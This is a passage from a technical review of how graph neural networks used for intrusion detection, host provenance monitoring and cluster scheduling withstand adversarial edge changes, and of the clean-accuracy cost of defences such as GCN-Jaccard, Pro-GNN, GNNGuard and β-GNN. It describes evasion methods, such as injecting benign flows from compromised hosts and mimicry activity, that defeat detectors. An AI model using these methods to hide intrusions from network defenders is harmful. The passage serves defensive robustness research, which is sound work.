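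Venturi and colleagues tested two GNNs, E-GraphSAGE on flow graphs and LineGraphSAGE on line graphs. They used two public traffic datasets, CTU-13, which includes traffic from several botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and ToN-IoT, which includes attacks on internet-connected devices. They trained a separate detector for each type of malicious traffic, with ten benign flows for every malicious one. Without an attack, E-GraphSAGE's detection rate (the share of malicious flows it flagged) averaged 93.4% on CTU-13 and 97.1% on ToN-IoT.

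After training, they then added between one and 20 benign flows from each compromised node to random destinations. On CTU-13, one added flow per node was enough to make E-GraphSAGE miss most malicious flows. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, but with more than five added flows per node, its detection rate fell below 50% in most cases. These attacks needed no substitute model, gradient or training data.

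Adding one benign flow per node is a large change because a single infected machine can account for many nodes, one for each port. In the test data for the Menti botnet, 201 compromised nodes sent 204 malicious flows, so the attack added about one benign flow for every malicious one. E-GraphSAGE summarises the flows at each endpoint and classifies a flow from the summaries of its two endpoints, so a single benign flow can make up half of the source's summary.

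The detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, lost almost nothing. This may be because the 202 compromised nodes in its test set sent 4,630 malicious flows, about 23 each, which outweigh a few added benign ones. Even adding 20 flows per node had no clear effect, which would make sense if a few nodes sent most of the malicious flows. Venturi and colleagues suggest instead that 202 compromised nodes were too few for the attack to matter. That seems less likely, because Menti had about the same number and the botnet detectors lost the most.

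Other additions to the graph did less damage. E-GraphSAGE's detection rate fell more slowly when the compromised nodes sent extra malicious flows instead of benign ones. For several types of traffic, it rose again at the largest numbers of extra flows, probably because these flows formed a pattern that the detector recognised. Adding one new endpoint had no visible effect on E-GraphSAGE. Its detection rate approached zero for almost all types of traffic only when the attack added 1,000 endpoints with 20 flows to each, for a total of 20,000 edges.

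Venturi and colleagues also changed the features of the malicious flows, for instance by increasing their duration or byte count. The two GNNs lost little accuracy. The detection rate of a random forest, which classifies each flow separately, fell to about 10% on CTU-13 under the largest changes. An MLP also classifies each flow separately, so it may have the same weakness.

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, repeated the attacks on E-GraphSAGE and tried to make it more robust with adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data. They first trained the model on clean traffic, then continued training with extra copies of benign flows moved to endpoints with few connections. When the attack added benign flows, the detection rate for Menti rose from 2.7% without adversarial training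 to 92.6% with it, averaged over the different numbers of added flows. Without an attack, both versions of the model detected every Menti flow.

Menti was the best case, and none of the hardened detectors caught everything. The extra training flows also resembled the test attack, since both consisted of benign flows in unusual places. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks similar to its training examples. The attackers in their tests also didn't adapt to the defence.

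### Activity on a single computer

Other detectors monitor activity inside a computer. They turn the operating system's audit log into a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge is a timestamped event, such as a process reading a file.

*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack from a recorded set. A malicious website exploited a flaw in a browser extension and downloaded a program. That program contacted the attacker, stole data and installed a second program, which scanned the network. Each step leaves edges in the provenance graph. Many detectors learn from normal activity and raise an alarm when part of the graph differs too much from it.

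Every program on the computer creates edges, so an intruder who controls one process can add many edges by making it behave like an ordinary program. However, the operating system lets the process open only files it has permission to open, and the intruder can't link two files directly, because events in the log involve a process. Repeating an action may not help the intruder much, because Sang and colleagues' system keeps only one copy of an edge that occurs several times between the same two nodes within a short period.

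Sang and colleagues assume that the audit log is reliable, so an intruder can't erase earlier events. This is a standard assumption for such detectors, but it can fail if the intruder gains enough control of the operating system to stop or alter the log. They also consider a poisoning attack, in which the intruder is already active while the detector is learning what normal activity looks like. Venturi and colleagues studied only evasion.

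Goyal and colleagues developed the usual test, a mimicry attack that surrounds malicious activity with benign-looking activity. According to *ProvAgent* (2026), earlier work found three older detectors, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, highly vulnerable to such attacks. Newer systems have done better:

- *ProvAgent* reports stable detection on one dataset. Its detector learns how each kind of program normally behaves, so benign activity that doesn't suit the program can make it look more suspicious.
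- *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes a system that combines several views of the graph. Adding 1,000 to 5,000 edges reduced its Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well alarms match the truth, only modestly and didn't hide the malicious activity.
- Sang and colleagues report that their system's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious node above a random benign one, fell by less than 10% under five types of attack.

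In each case, the developers tested their own system. The mimicry attack also predates these systems, so the results provide little evidence of how well they would withstand an attacker who designs new activity to defeat one of them.

The papers also disagree about which detectors are vulnerable. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* concludes that detectors that score individual nodes or edges can withstand changes to the surrounding graph. Sang and colleagues argue that GNNs are vulnerable because added edges change a malicious node's neighbourhood. Both could be right if the result depends on where the new edges attach. On citation graphs, attacking a node directly also did far more damage than attacking it through its neighbours.

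### Calls between services

A large website usually consists of many separate programs, called services. When a customer pays, the checkout service may call a payment service, which calls a fraud-checking service. In a graph for fault detection, the nodes are services and the edges are calls between them, recorded by monitoring software. Features can include response times and error rates. The GNN predicts which service is causing a problem.

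An outsider who can only use the public website has little influence on these edges. They can make some calls more frequent by sending more requests, and they may trigger a call that rarely happens, but the website's code determines which services can call each other. To add an arbitrary edge, an attacker would have to take over a service, which would put them in a similar position to the intruder in a company network.

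### Jobs and schedulers

A cluster is a group of computers that share work. Its scheduler decides which task runs next, and often on which machine. Schedulers commonly represent a job as a directed acyclic graph, in which the nodes are tasks and an edge from one task to another means the second needs the first one's output. Decima, an early GNN-based scheduler, scores every task group that is ready to run and chooses the highest-scoring one.

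The person who submits a job usually declares its dependencies, directly or through the software they use. They can therefore change the edges of their own job, but not those of other people's jobs. Changing the edges can harm that job. If they leave out a real dependency, a task may start before its input exists, and if they add an unnecessary one, the job may have to wait.

Misreporting a task's features, such as its expected duration, may be safer for the user. Wu, Barrett and colleagues studied whether users of Decima could gain this way in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (2022). They used formal verification, which proves a property for a whole range of inputs instead of testing examples. In many of the cases they checked, users couldn't gain by misreporting their jobs, but in some they could. The properties they verified involve changes to features, so the results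 don't show how much a user could gain by changing edges.

In job-shop scheduling, a similar problem in a factory, the nodes are operations, such as drilling a hole in a part. Some edges join consecutive operations on the same part, and others join operations that need the same machine. These edges come from production plans and lists of machines, which outsiders normally can't edit, so a wrong edge is more likely to come from a planner's mistake than from an outsider.

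### What happens when dependencies disappear

Removing a dependency can make a schedule longer, even though it gives the scheduler more freedom. Suppose two machines have to run three tasks: A and B, which take two hours each, and C, which takes four. The scheduler always starts the shortest task that is ready. If B depends on A, the scheduler starts A and C first, then B when A finishes, and all three tasks are done after four hours. If B doesn't depend on A, the scheduler starts A and B first and C two hours later, so the work takes six hours.

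*A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li et al., 2022) used this effect to test scheduling rules. Deleting a dependency keeps every previously possible schedule possible, so the best schedule can't become longer. Any increase in the makespan, the time until all the work is finished, was therefore due to the scheduling rule.

They tested three rules on jobs from TPC-H, a database benchmark. "Shortest job first" is the rule from the example. "Critical path" prioritizes the chain of tasks that holds up the rest of the work, and Tetris fits tasks together according to their duration and resource needs. The table shows the change in makespan after random deletions and after the most damaging deletions that any of four search methods found.

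| Rule | 50 jobs, random | 50 jobs, chosen | 100 jobs, random | 100 jobs, chosen | 150 jobs, random | 150 jobs, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | −0.5% | +1.5% | −1.7% | +0.5% | −1.0% | +1.4% |
| Critical path | +1.5% | +9.6% | +1.6% | +9.2% | −0.6% | +6.8% |
| Tetris | +4.3% | +14.2% | +4.2% | +15.4% | +4.9% | +13.0% |

Tetris had the largest increases in schedule length but still produced shorter schedules than shortest job first after the attack. Accidental changes can also cause delays. In these results, random deletions lengthened the schedule in five of nine cases, although Lu and colleagues write that such deletions usually shorten it.

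This attacker is stronger than a normal cluster user because they can delete dependencies from anyone's job and run the scheduler repeatedly to see which deletions do the most damage. Also, none of the three rules uses a GNN.

Lu and colleagues tested one neural network, MatNet, on a route-planning problem where the attacker could halve chosen distances between cities. With 100 cities, MatNet's routes became 2.0% longer, compared with 5.0% for a simple rule that always visits the nearest city and 0.6% for a strong conventional solver. MatNet wasn't unusually fragile in this test, but the attacker reduced distances rather than removing dependencies, which is a different kind of change.

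More direct evidence on GNN schedulers comes from *On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling* (2026), which doesn't involve an attacker. Hattay, Ngole Mboula and colleagues trained some schedulers on wide graphs, where many tasks can run at the same time, and others on graphs with long chains of dependent tasks. They then tested each scheduler on both kinds of graph and on machines with different speeds and power use. The schedulers failed in some combinations, which the researchers attribute to structural differences between the training and test graphs. A GNN scheduler can thus depend heavily on the shape of a job. But these graphs differed as a whole, so the study doesn't show whether a few changed edges would cause similar failures.

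### Faults as structure perturbations

Faults can also change edges, but nobody chooses those changes to cause the most harm. On citation graphs, random edges did much less damage than Nettack's edges, so faults should usually do less damage than an attack of the same size. But faults aren't necessarily random, and they can be much larger than an attack.

Lost telemetry, for example, can change the graph. Some networks examine only a sample of packets to save resources. If a router records one packet in 100, a flow of 300 packets has about a 95% chance of appearing in the data, while a flow of one packet has a 1% chance. Sampling therefore removes mostly short flows. A network scan can consist of many short flows from one machine, so the lost edges may be the pattern that a detector needs. Service graphs have a similar problem when monitoring software records only a sample of requests, because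 rare calls are the most likely to go missing.

An outage can remove all the edges that one sensor would have recorded, which may also make a later attack easier. In the averaging example, an attacker needs to add 22 edges to change the prediction for a node with 20 neighbours. If an outage first removes the edges to 15 of those neighbours, the attacker needs to add only seven.

A graph can also be out of date. *TFR-GNN* (2026) describes a scheduler that uses one graph for the tasks and another for the machines, where edges in the machine graph represent bandwidth. If a network link fails but remains in the machine graph, the scheduler may plan to send data over it. *TFR-GNN* deals with the failure of whole machines rather than links. It explains that a scheduler that always aims for the earliest finish can put too much important work on fast but unreliable machines.

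In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a deleted dependency really was gone, so the tasks could safely run in any order. But if a user forgets to declare a dependency, the task still needs its input, and it may fail or produce a wrong result however well the scheduler copes with the changed graph. An unnecessary dependency may delay the job but doesn't make the result wrong.

### What an edge budget leaves out

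The usual perturbation budget, which Aslan and colleagues also use, counts added and deleted edges the same way, regardless of which nodes they join. It therefore overstates what some attackers can do.

The ban on deletions may not weaken Nettack much, since Nettack almost always chose to add edges on Cora. It would weaken Metattack more, since Metattack also made some deletions.

For both attacks, the larger restriction is where an intruder can add edges. If an attacker controls ten of Cora's 2,485 nodes and can add or remove only edges that touch those ten, they can alter about 25,000 of the 3.1 million node pairs, or 0.8%. Unlike an attacker who uses Metattack, a real intruder may also know only part of the graph and none of the training labels.

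In other ways, an intruder can do more than a small edge budget allows. Aslan and colleagues allowed Nettack one to five edges per target and let Metattack change 10% or 20% of all edges. Venturi and colleagues added up to 20 flows per compromised node. For Menti, that adds 4,020 flows to a test graph with 8,558 edges. Adding just one flow per compromised node increased the listed number of edges in the CTU-13 graphs by 1% to 3%, which was enough to defeat E-GraphSAGE.

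The usual budget also assumes a fixed set of nodes, while an intruder can contact new endpoints. In a flow graph, each new edge has its own features, which the intruder can also influence. In a line graph, one new flow can create dozens of edges. If its source already has 10 flows and its destination has 50, the new node has 60 neighbours. A budget of five edges would exclude this attack, even though the intruder makes only one connection.

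The attacker's goal may also differ. Adversarial accuracy counts all errors equally, but a missed intrusion and a false alarm have different consequences. Venturi and colleagues point out that an intruder could try to cause so many false alarms that the detector becomes useless. Their attack experiments measured only the detection rate, so they don't show how well this would work.

A more realistic test for an intrusion detector would let the attacker add many flows, but only from machines they control. It would test deletions separately, using patterns that match real outages and sampling. A test for a scheduler should let the attacker edit only their own jobs, and should subject them to the delays and failures that false dependencies cause.

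## Why do defences lose accuracy on clean graphs?

Most defences look for a property that an attacker's edges tend to have, such as joining two nodes with different features, but some genuine edges have it too. Users usually don't know whether anyone has attacked the graph, so the defence deletes or weakens suspicious edges either way. On a clean graph all of those edges are genuine, and the model loses whatever they contributed. On citation graphs this has lowered accuracy by between zero and about nine percentage points. On Squirrel, three of the four defences that Aslan and colleagues tested were more than 22 points less accurate than an undefended GCN.

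### A filter with known error rates

Suppose a filter deletes 90% of the edges that an attacker added and wrongly deletes 10% of the genuine ones. Cora has 5,069 edges. If the attacker adds 20% more, or 1,014, the filter deletes about 913 of these and 507 genuine edges. The share of false edges falls from 17% to 2%, which is probably worth the loss of the genuine edges. If nobody has attacked the graph, the filter still deletes 507 genuine edges, for no benefit.

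The filter deletes more genuine edges for each false one as the attack gets smaller. If an attacker adds fewer than about 563 edges to Cora, or 11% of its total, the filter deletes more genuine edges than false ones. If an attacker adds five edges to a single paper, the filter deletes four or five false edges and 507 genuine ones. That may protect the attacked paper, but many others lose neighbours. A paper with four edges has a 34% chance of losing at least one. A paper with one edge has a 10% chance of losing its only neighbour, and a GCN then has to classify it from its own features, as an MLP would.

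Real defences show the same pattern. Zhang and Zitnik (2020) tested their defence, GNNGUARD, on Cora. It raised a GCN's accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6% when Metattack changed 5% of the edges, but from 53.1% to 72.9% when it changed 25%.

### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

GCN-Jaccard is the simplest of these defences. Before training, it calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes joined by each edge and deletes the edges with low scores. Wu and colleagues, who proposed it, deleted only edges between papers with no words in common.

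A higher threshold can delete edges between papers on the same topic, as the five-paper graph shows. Papers 1 and 2 have identical features, and so do papers 4 and 5, so the edges 1–2 and 4–5 score 1. The edges 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 all score 1/2, because paper 3 contains both words. Only 3–4 joins papers on different topics, but no threshold can separate it from the other two. A threshold above 1/2 deletes all three, leaving paper 3 with the same tie between two classes that it had under the MLP. Edges between dissimilar papers on the same topic are also some of the most useful, since the neighbour adds words that the paper's own abstract lacks.

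Wu and colleagues found that their defence, with the threshold at zero, barely changed a GCN's accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. They left out runs with an accuracy of 75% or less on Cora-ML and 65% or less on Citeseer, because the results varied so much. They argue that few genuine edges join papers with no shared words, and that averaging over very different neighbours blurs a node's features anyway.

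GCN-Jaccard can fail completely on other graphs. *PROSPECT* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared defences on eight clean graphs. On PolBlogs, a GCN had an accuracy of 94.8% and GCN-Jaccard 50.9%, which is about what guessing would achieve with two classes. The blogs have no features, so Wu and colleagues used an identity matrix, which gives each blog one feature that no other blog has. Deng and colleagues seem to have done the same, since they list 1,490 features, the number of blogs in the full dataset. No two blogs then share a feature, so every edge scores zero and the filter deletes every edge. This leaves the model with only each blog's identity, which doesn't help it classify a blog whose label it has never seen. GCN-Jaccard's accuracy was still exactly 50.88% after Metattack had changed 5% or 15% of the edges, which supports this explanation.

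On Texas, a graph of 183 web pages, GCN-Jaccard matched the undefended GCN's accuracy to two decimal places, both on the clean graph and under attack. The filter presumably deleted no edges, so it didn't affect accuracy in either case.

### Keeping the strongest patterns

GCN-SVD filters the graph using only the adjacency matrix, not the node features. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. GCN-SVD keeps only the strongest patterns and trains a GCN on the result. Entezari and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after finding that Nettack mostly changes the weak patterns.

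A dense group of nodes produces a strong pattern, while an isolated edge contributes mostly to weak ones. In the five-paper graph, the strongest pattern comes from the triangle of database papers. If GCN-SVD kept only that pattern, edge 1–3 would have a weight of 0.66 instead of 1, and edge 4–5 a weight of only 0.12. Papers 1 and 4, which are not linked, would get a weight of 0.38. Paper 4 would then be more strongly connected to a database paper than to the only other paper on its own topic. In practice GCN-SVD keeps many patterns, but genuine edges in the sparse parts of a large graph still lose weight in the same way.

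The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how well a few patterns describe the graph. GCN-SVD suits PolBlogs because the blogs form two camps that mostly link to their own side. In tests by Deng and colleagues, it reached 93.6% on PolBlogs, 1.2 points below the GCN. On Cora, which has seven classes and few edges per paper, it scored 6.5 points below the GCN.

### Learning a new graph during training

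*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced Pro-GNN, which assumes that a clean graph is sparse, has low rank (a few patterns describe it well) and mostly joins nodes with similar features. Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix *S* while it trains the GCN, instead of filtering the graph once.

The matrix *S* starts out equal to *A*. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sets out the update, which happens every few training steps. It begins with a gradient step on *S* to reduce

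$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \lambda_1 \lVert S-A\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{u,v} S_{uv}\left\lVert \frac{x_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the GCN's error on the labelled nodes. The second penalises changes to the original graph, and the third penalises edges between nodes with different features, where *x* is a node's feature vector and *d* is the sum of its edge weights. After the gradient step, Pro-GNN subtracts a small amount from every singular value of *S* and sets any negative results to zero, which removes weak patterns. It then shrinks the entries of *S* in the same way, which removes weak edges, and clips them to between 0 and 1.

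On a clean graph, these steps weaken genuine edges that join unlike nodes or belong to weak patterns, but the first two terms counteract this. If an edge helps the GCN classify the labelled nodes, weakening it raises the training error, so the next gradient step tends to restore it. GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD change the graph before training starts, so they cannot restore edges in this way. This may be why Pro-GNN usually loses less accuracy.

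The correction takes a lot of memory and training time. *S* has an entry for every pair of nodes, or about 389 million for Pubmed. Aslan and colleagues' 16 GB graphics card ran out of memory on that graph, and training on the smaller Squirrel graph took almost two days.

### Giving suspicious neighbours less weight

Other defences keep the graph and change how the GNN combines neighbours. In its hidden layers, RGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector, and gives nodes with high variance less weight in their neighbours' sums. This is meant to limit the influence of attacked nodes, which should have high variance because they receive conflicting information. But an unattacked node with varied neighbours can have equally high variance, and RGCN then reduces the weight of useful information.

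GNNGuard, the defence by Zhang and Zitnik, calculates the cosine similarity between a node's current vector and each neighbour's in every layer, and gives more similar neighbours more weight. Suppose a node has four neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. GNNGuard gives the node itself a weight of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 in proportion to similarity, so the neighbours get 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. With a simple mean, each neighbour would get 0.2. GNNGuard then uses a learned function to choose which edges to cut. Because cutting many edges in one layer can destabilise training, it also carries over part of each edge's weight from the previous layer.

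Zhang and Zitnik report that GNNs were about as accurate on clean graphs with GNNGuard as without it. Deng and colleagues found much larger losses. GNNGuard was less accurate than a GCN by 5.9 points on Cora, 8.9 on Cora-ML and 30.7 on UAI, a graph with 19 classes. On UAI its accuracy was 32.8%, while an MLP reached 61.7%. Lost edges can't explain accuracy so far below the MLP's, so the training probably went wrong as well. On PolBlogs GNNGuard failed in the same way as GCN-Jaccard, because blogs with no shared features have a cosine similarity of zero.

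For graphs where neighbours have different features but similar positions, Zhang and Zitnik replaced the feature vectors with counts of the small shapes around each node, such as triangles and stars. This version of GNNGuard doesn't need features, so it might avoid the collapse on PolBlogs. They tested it on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes. A GCN was 83.4% accurate without an attack and 38.5% accurate under Nettack, and GNNGuard raised the accuracy under Nettack to 71.5%. They don't report GNNGuard's accuracy on these graphs without an attack, so its effect on clean accuracy there is unknown.

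Another option is to replace the mean over neighbours with a statistic that outliers affect less, such as the median. This limits the damage from a few inserted neighbours with extreme scores. It doesn't help in the averaging example, where all scores are +1 or −1, because the median changes sign too once the inserted nodes are in the majority. The median also discards information that only a minority of genuine neighbours carry. If two of a paper's five neighbours contain the word "query", the mean for that word is 0.4 and the median is 0. Most words occur in only a small share of abstracts, so the median would erase much of what the neighbours contribute. Geisler and colleagues proposed a compromise called the soft median, a weighted mean that gives less weight to neighbours far from the median.

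### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training leaves the graph alone and changes the model's parameters. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{|\Delta E|\le b}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(E', X),\, y\big).$$

At each training step, an attack looks for harmful changes within the budget *b*, and the model then adjusts its parameters to reduce its error on the changed graph. Deng and colleagues list random edge flips, projected gradient descent and Nettack as attacks that researchers have used for this.

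Here the clean graph keeps its edges, but the model learns to rely on them less. A model that has to withstand four inserted edges can't rely on the neighbours of a node that has only two, even when both are genuine. It could still rely on the neighbours of a node with 20 edges. But a GCN uses the same learned weights for every node, so weights that protect nodes with few edges can also make the model less accurate on well-connected ones.

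Deng and colleagues list lower clean accuracy as one risk of adversarial training, along with slower training and weak protection against poisoning. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the model trains only on variations of the poisoned graph. Clean accuracy doesn't necessarily fall, though. The hardened intrusion detector that Galli and colleagues trained still found every Menti flow when there was no attack, although that figure doesn't count false alarms.

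### Clean accuracy in two comparisons

The table shows the clean accuracy that Aslan and colleagues measured in their Metattack experiment. "Memory" means that the method ran out of memory.

| Model | Cora | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 83.6% | 87.1% | 67.4% | 58.4% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 80.7% | 87.1% | 54.5% | 35.8% |
| GCN-SVD | 78.4% | memory | 47.8% | 32.0% |
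| RGCN | 83.5% | memory | 56.6% | 36.0% |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7% | memory | 66.5% | 48.2% |
| MLP | 62.3% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 33.7% |

On Squirrel, GCN-SVD was less accurate than the MLP, and GCN-Jaccard and RGCN were only about two points more accurate, so these defences removed nearly all the benefit of having a graph. The usual explanation is heterophily. If most genuine edges join nodes of different classes, a defence that removes such edges or gives them less weight will affect most of the graph.

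That can't be the whole explanation, because losing uninformative edges would not lower accuracy. On Squirrel, whether two articles are linked is almost unrelated to whether they share a class, yet using the edges raises accuracy from 33.7% to 58.4%. Squirrel's duplicate nodes probably account for much of this gain, and a defence that reweights or deletes edges could make them harder to match. With the duplicates removed, an undefended GCN reaches only 34.8%, about the same as the three weakest defences in the table. The large losses on Squirrel may therefore not be typical of heterophilous graphs.

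Deng and colleagues used a wider range of graphs, with the same 10% of nodes for training. Texas and UAI are heterophilous, with homophily ratios of 0.06 and 0.36.

| Model | Cora | PolBlogs | Texas | Chameleon | UAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 84.2% | 94.8% | 51.3% | 56.7% | 63.5% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 83.0% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 61.1% |
| GCN-SVD | 77.7% | 93.6% | 51.0% | 47.9% | 50.6% |
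| RGCN | 83.9% | 94.9% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 54.8% |
| GNNGuard | 78.3% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| Pro-GNN | 83.8% | 94.8% | 51.8% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| MLP | 65.7% | 52.2% | 65.7% | 42.7% | 61.7% |

They also tested STABLE, which learns node features that are hard to disturb and then uses them to repair the graph. On the eight clean graphs, these six defences were less accurate than the GCN in 37 of 48 cases. Deng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the defences deleting useful edges. On Texas, where the edges reduce a GCN's accuracy and the MLP is 14 points more accurate, most of the defences lost little or no accuracy. A low homophily ratio alone therefore doesn't predict a large loss.

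Both studies tested RGCN and GCN-SVD on Chameleon, but they reported different losses in accuracy. RGCN lost 10.7 points in the first study and 1.0 in the second, while GCN-SVD lost 19.6 and 8.8. Each defence had almost the same accuracy in both studies, but the undefended GCN scored 67.4% in the first and 56.7% in the second. Aslan and colleagues tuned the GCN on clean graphs but ran the rival defences with suggested settings, which may have made the defences appear to lose more accuracy than they need to.

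### Does a defence have to lose accuracy?

Some loss of accuracy on clean graphs is unavoidable when a node's features don't identify its class. Suppose a node's features fit classes A and B equally well, and it has two neighbours in A and four in B. It could be an A node to which an attacker has added four edges, or a B node with two unusual neighbours. A classifier has to predict the same class in both cases, because it receives the same graph and features. If it predicts A to withstand the attack, it will misclassify the genuine B node.

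A GCN doesn't make the best use of a clean graph, so another model can be more accurate both with and without an attack. EvenNet, for example, uses only nodes at even distances. In a two-class graph, a neighbour's neighbour belongs to the node's own class whether every edge joins opposite classes or every edge joins nodes of the same class. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, EvenNet was more accurate than a GCN on seven of the eight clean graphs. The exception was Chameleon, where its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 56.7% for the GCN. EvenNet was also more accurate on all four graphs for which they report results after Metattack had changed 5% or 15% of the edges. On PolBlogs, STABLE lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on the clean graph and had an accuracy of 88.6% with 15% of the edges changed, compared with 67.5% for the GCN.

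The evidence for Pro-GNN is weaker. Aslan and colleagues found it 1.1 points more accurate than a GCN on clean Cora, and 4.1 points more accurate on the papers that Nettack later targeted. Deng and colleagues found it 0.4 points less accurate on Cora, though slightly more accurate on four of their other graphs. These differences are mostly within the variation between runs, so Pro-GNN may lose no accuracy on some homophilous graphs, but a reliable gain is doubtful.

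Newer methods don't always do better. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) gives each edge a robustness score. The method trains a GNN, then builds a second graph by connecting nodes whose hidden vectors are close together. The worst scores go to edges in the original graph whose endpoints are far apart in the second one, because small changes there can have a large effect on the output. Deleting the worst 20% of edges lowered a GCN's accuracy on clean Citeseer from 68.4% to 66.2%.

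Wang then added harmful edges after training. Under the strongest attack, which added about 15% more edges, accuracy fell to 66.2% for the GCN on the original graph, compared with 66.3% for the one on the pruned graph. Under weaker attacks, the GCN on the original graph was still more accurate, such as by 1.3 points when the attack added 5%. By the arithmetic used earlier for two classifiers, pruning gives higher average accuracy only if the graph is under the strongest attack more than about 96% of the time. Wang reports the best test accuracy reached during training, so a difference of 0.1 points is meaningless. The pruned model was more stable, but mainly because it had already lost the accuracy that the attack would have removed.

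*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its model was more accurate than a GCN on all eight clean graphs tested, scoring 85.6% against 83.3% on Cora and 66.7% against 46.4% on Texas. The model maps the features into three spaces and compares each node with its neighbours in each space. It treats a neighbour as suspicious if its similarity to the node is far above or below what is typical for that node's neighbours. If all of a node's neighbours are dissimilar to it, none stands out, so the filter can keep them. The filter therefore avoids the assumption of homophily that makes GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard less accurate on clean graphs.

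The filter also skips nodes with few neighbours. On Cora, the best minimum number of neighbours was seven, and the average paper has about four edges, so most papers keep all their neighbours. The filter still seems to help under attack, since removing it lowered accuracy on Cora from 85.5% to 83.5% when the attacker had changed 5% of the edges.

Other parts of the model may explain much of the clean gain. GJDNet replaces the usual output layer with one that places each class inside a sphere, and it can refuse to classify a node that lies outside every sphere. Cui and colleagues don't explain how these refusals count towards accuracy, and they don't compare GJDNet with an MLP. Deng and colleagues' MLP reached 65.7% on Texas, close to GJDNet's 66.7%, so GJDNet may gain little accuracy from the edges there, although the two studies may have split the data differently.

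Even the older defences, GCN-Jaccard and RGCN, were more accurate than the undefended GCN on all eight clean graphs in this comparison, including Cora, where Aslan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both found small losses. Whether a defence gains or loses a point or two evidently depends on the data split and the settings, while the collapse in accuracy on PolBlogs follows from the method itself.

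## How does an ensemble with an MLP work?

β-GNN keeps every edge. It runs a GNN on the graph as it is, runs an MLP on the node features alone, and averages the two outputs. It has no filter that could delete genuine edges from a clean graph. But the MLP, which is usually the less accurate of the two models, now affects every prediction. How well the average withstands an attack depends on the weight β, on how confident the MLP is, and on whether the attack comes before or after training.

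### Nodes that only one model classifies correctly

Averaging two models is most useful when they fail on different nodes. Deng and colleagues counted how often this happens on Cora and UAI, using GraphSAGE as the GNN. They repeated the count after Metattack poisoned each graph by changing 15% of its edges. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three by subtraction.

| Share of test nodes | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | UAI, clean | UAI, attacked |
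|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP correct | 59.96% | 59.96% | 61.08% | 61.08% |
| GraphSAGE correct | 83.50% | 71.38% | 55.09% | 41.24% |
| At least one correct | 88.68% | 82.80% | 70.09% | 66.91% |
| Both correct | 54.78% | 48.54% | 46.08% | 35.41% |
| Only the MLP correct | 5.18% | 11.42% | 15.00% | 25.67% |
| Only GraphSAGE correct | 28.72% | 22.84% | 9.01% | 5.83% |

On clean Cora, the MLP is right and GraphSAGE wrong on only about 5% of the papers. The attack lowers GraphSAGE's accuracy by 12.1 points, but the share of papers that at least one model classifies correctly falls by only 5.9 points. So about half of GraphSAGE's lost accuracy is on papers that the MLP still classifies correctly. On UAI, the MLP is the better model even before the attack.

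Always picking the right model for each paper would give an accuracy of 88.68% on clean Cora and 82.80% on attacked Cora. β-GNN can't do this because it uses the same weight for every paper. The weight matters only when the models disagree, because if both give their highest probability to the same class, so does any weighted average of the two. Any weighted average of these two models would therefore classify at least 54.78% of the papers correctly on clean Cora and 48.54% on attacked Cora.

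An average can occasionally be right when both models are wrong. Suppose the GNN gives three classes the probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0), the MLP gives (0.45, 0, 0.55), and the true class is the first. Each model predicts a different wrong class, but the equal average is (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), so the ensemble predicts the first class. Such cases are probably too rare to raise the ensemble's maximum accuracy much.

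GraphSAGE needs a separate MLP because it applies the same weights to every node. Each of its layers has one learned matrix for the node's own features and another for the mean of its neighbours' features. Setting the second matrix to zero would make GraphSAGE act like an MLP, but it would do so for all nodes at once, and on Cora most nodes have helpful neighbours.

*Less is More* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that combines a GCN and an MLP by contrastive learning, which trains the two to produce matching vectors for the same node. The method was less accurate than its competitors on clean Cora, but it overtook strong ones as Metattack changed more edges, up to 25%.

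### The weighted average

The output of β-GNN for a node is

$$\hat{y} = \beta\,\hat{y}_{\text{GNN}} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{y}_{\text{MLP}}.$$

Suppose a task has two classes, and the GNN gives the true class a probability of 0.4 while the MLP gives it 0.8. With β = 0.5, the ensemble gives it 0.6 and classifies the node correctly. With β = 0.9, the ensemble gives it 0.44 and is wrong.

β is a single number for the whole graph, and training adjusts it along with the parameters θ of the GNN and ψ of the MLP. Aslan and colleagues write the goal as

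$$\min_{\theta,\psi,\beta}\;\max_{|\Delta E|\le b}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\beta f_\theta(E',X)+(1-\beta)\,m_\psi(X),\,y\big).$$

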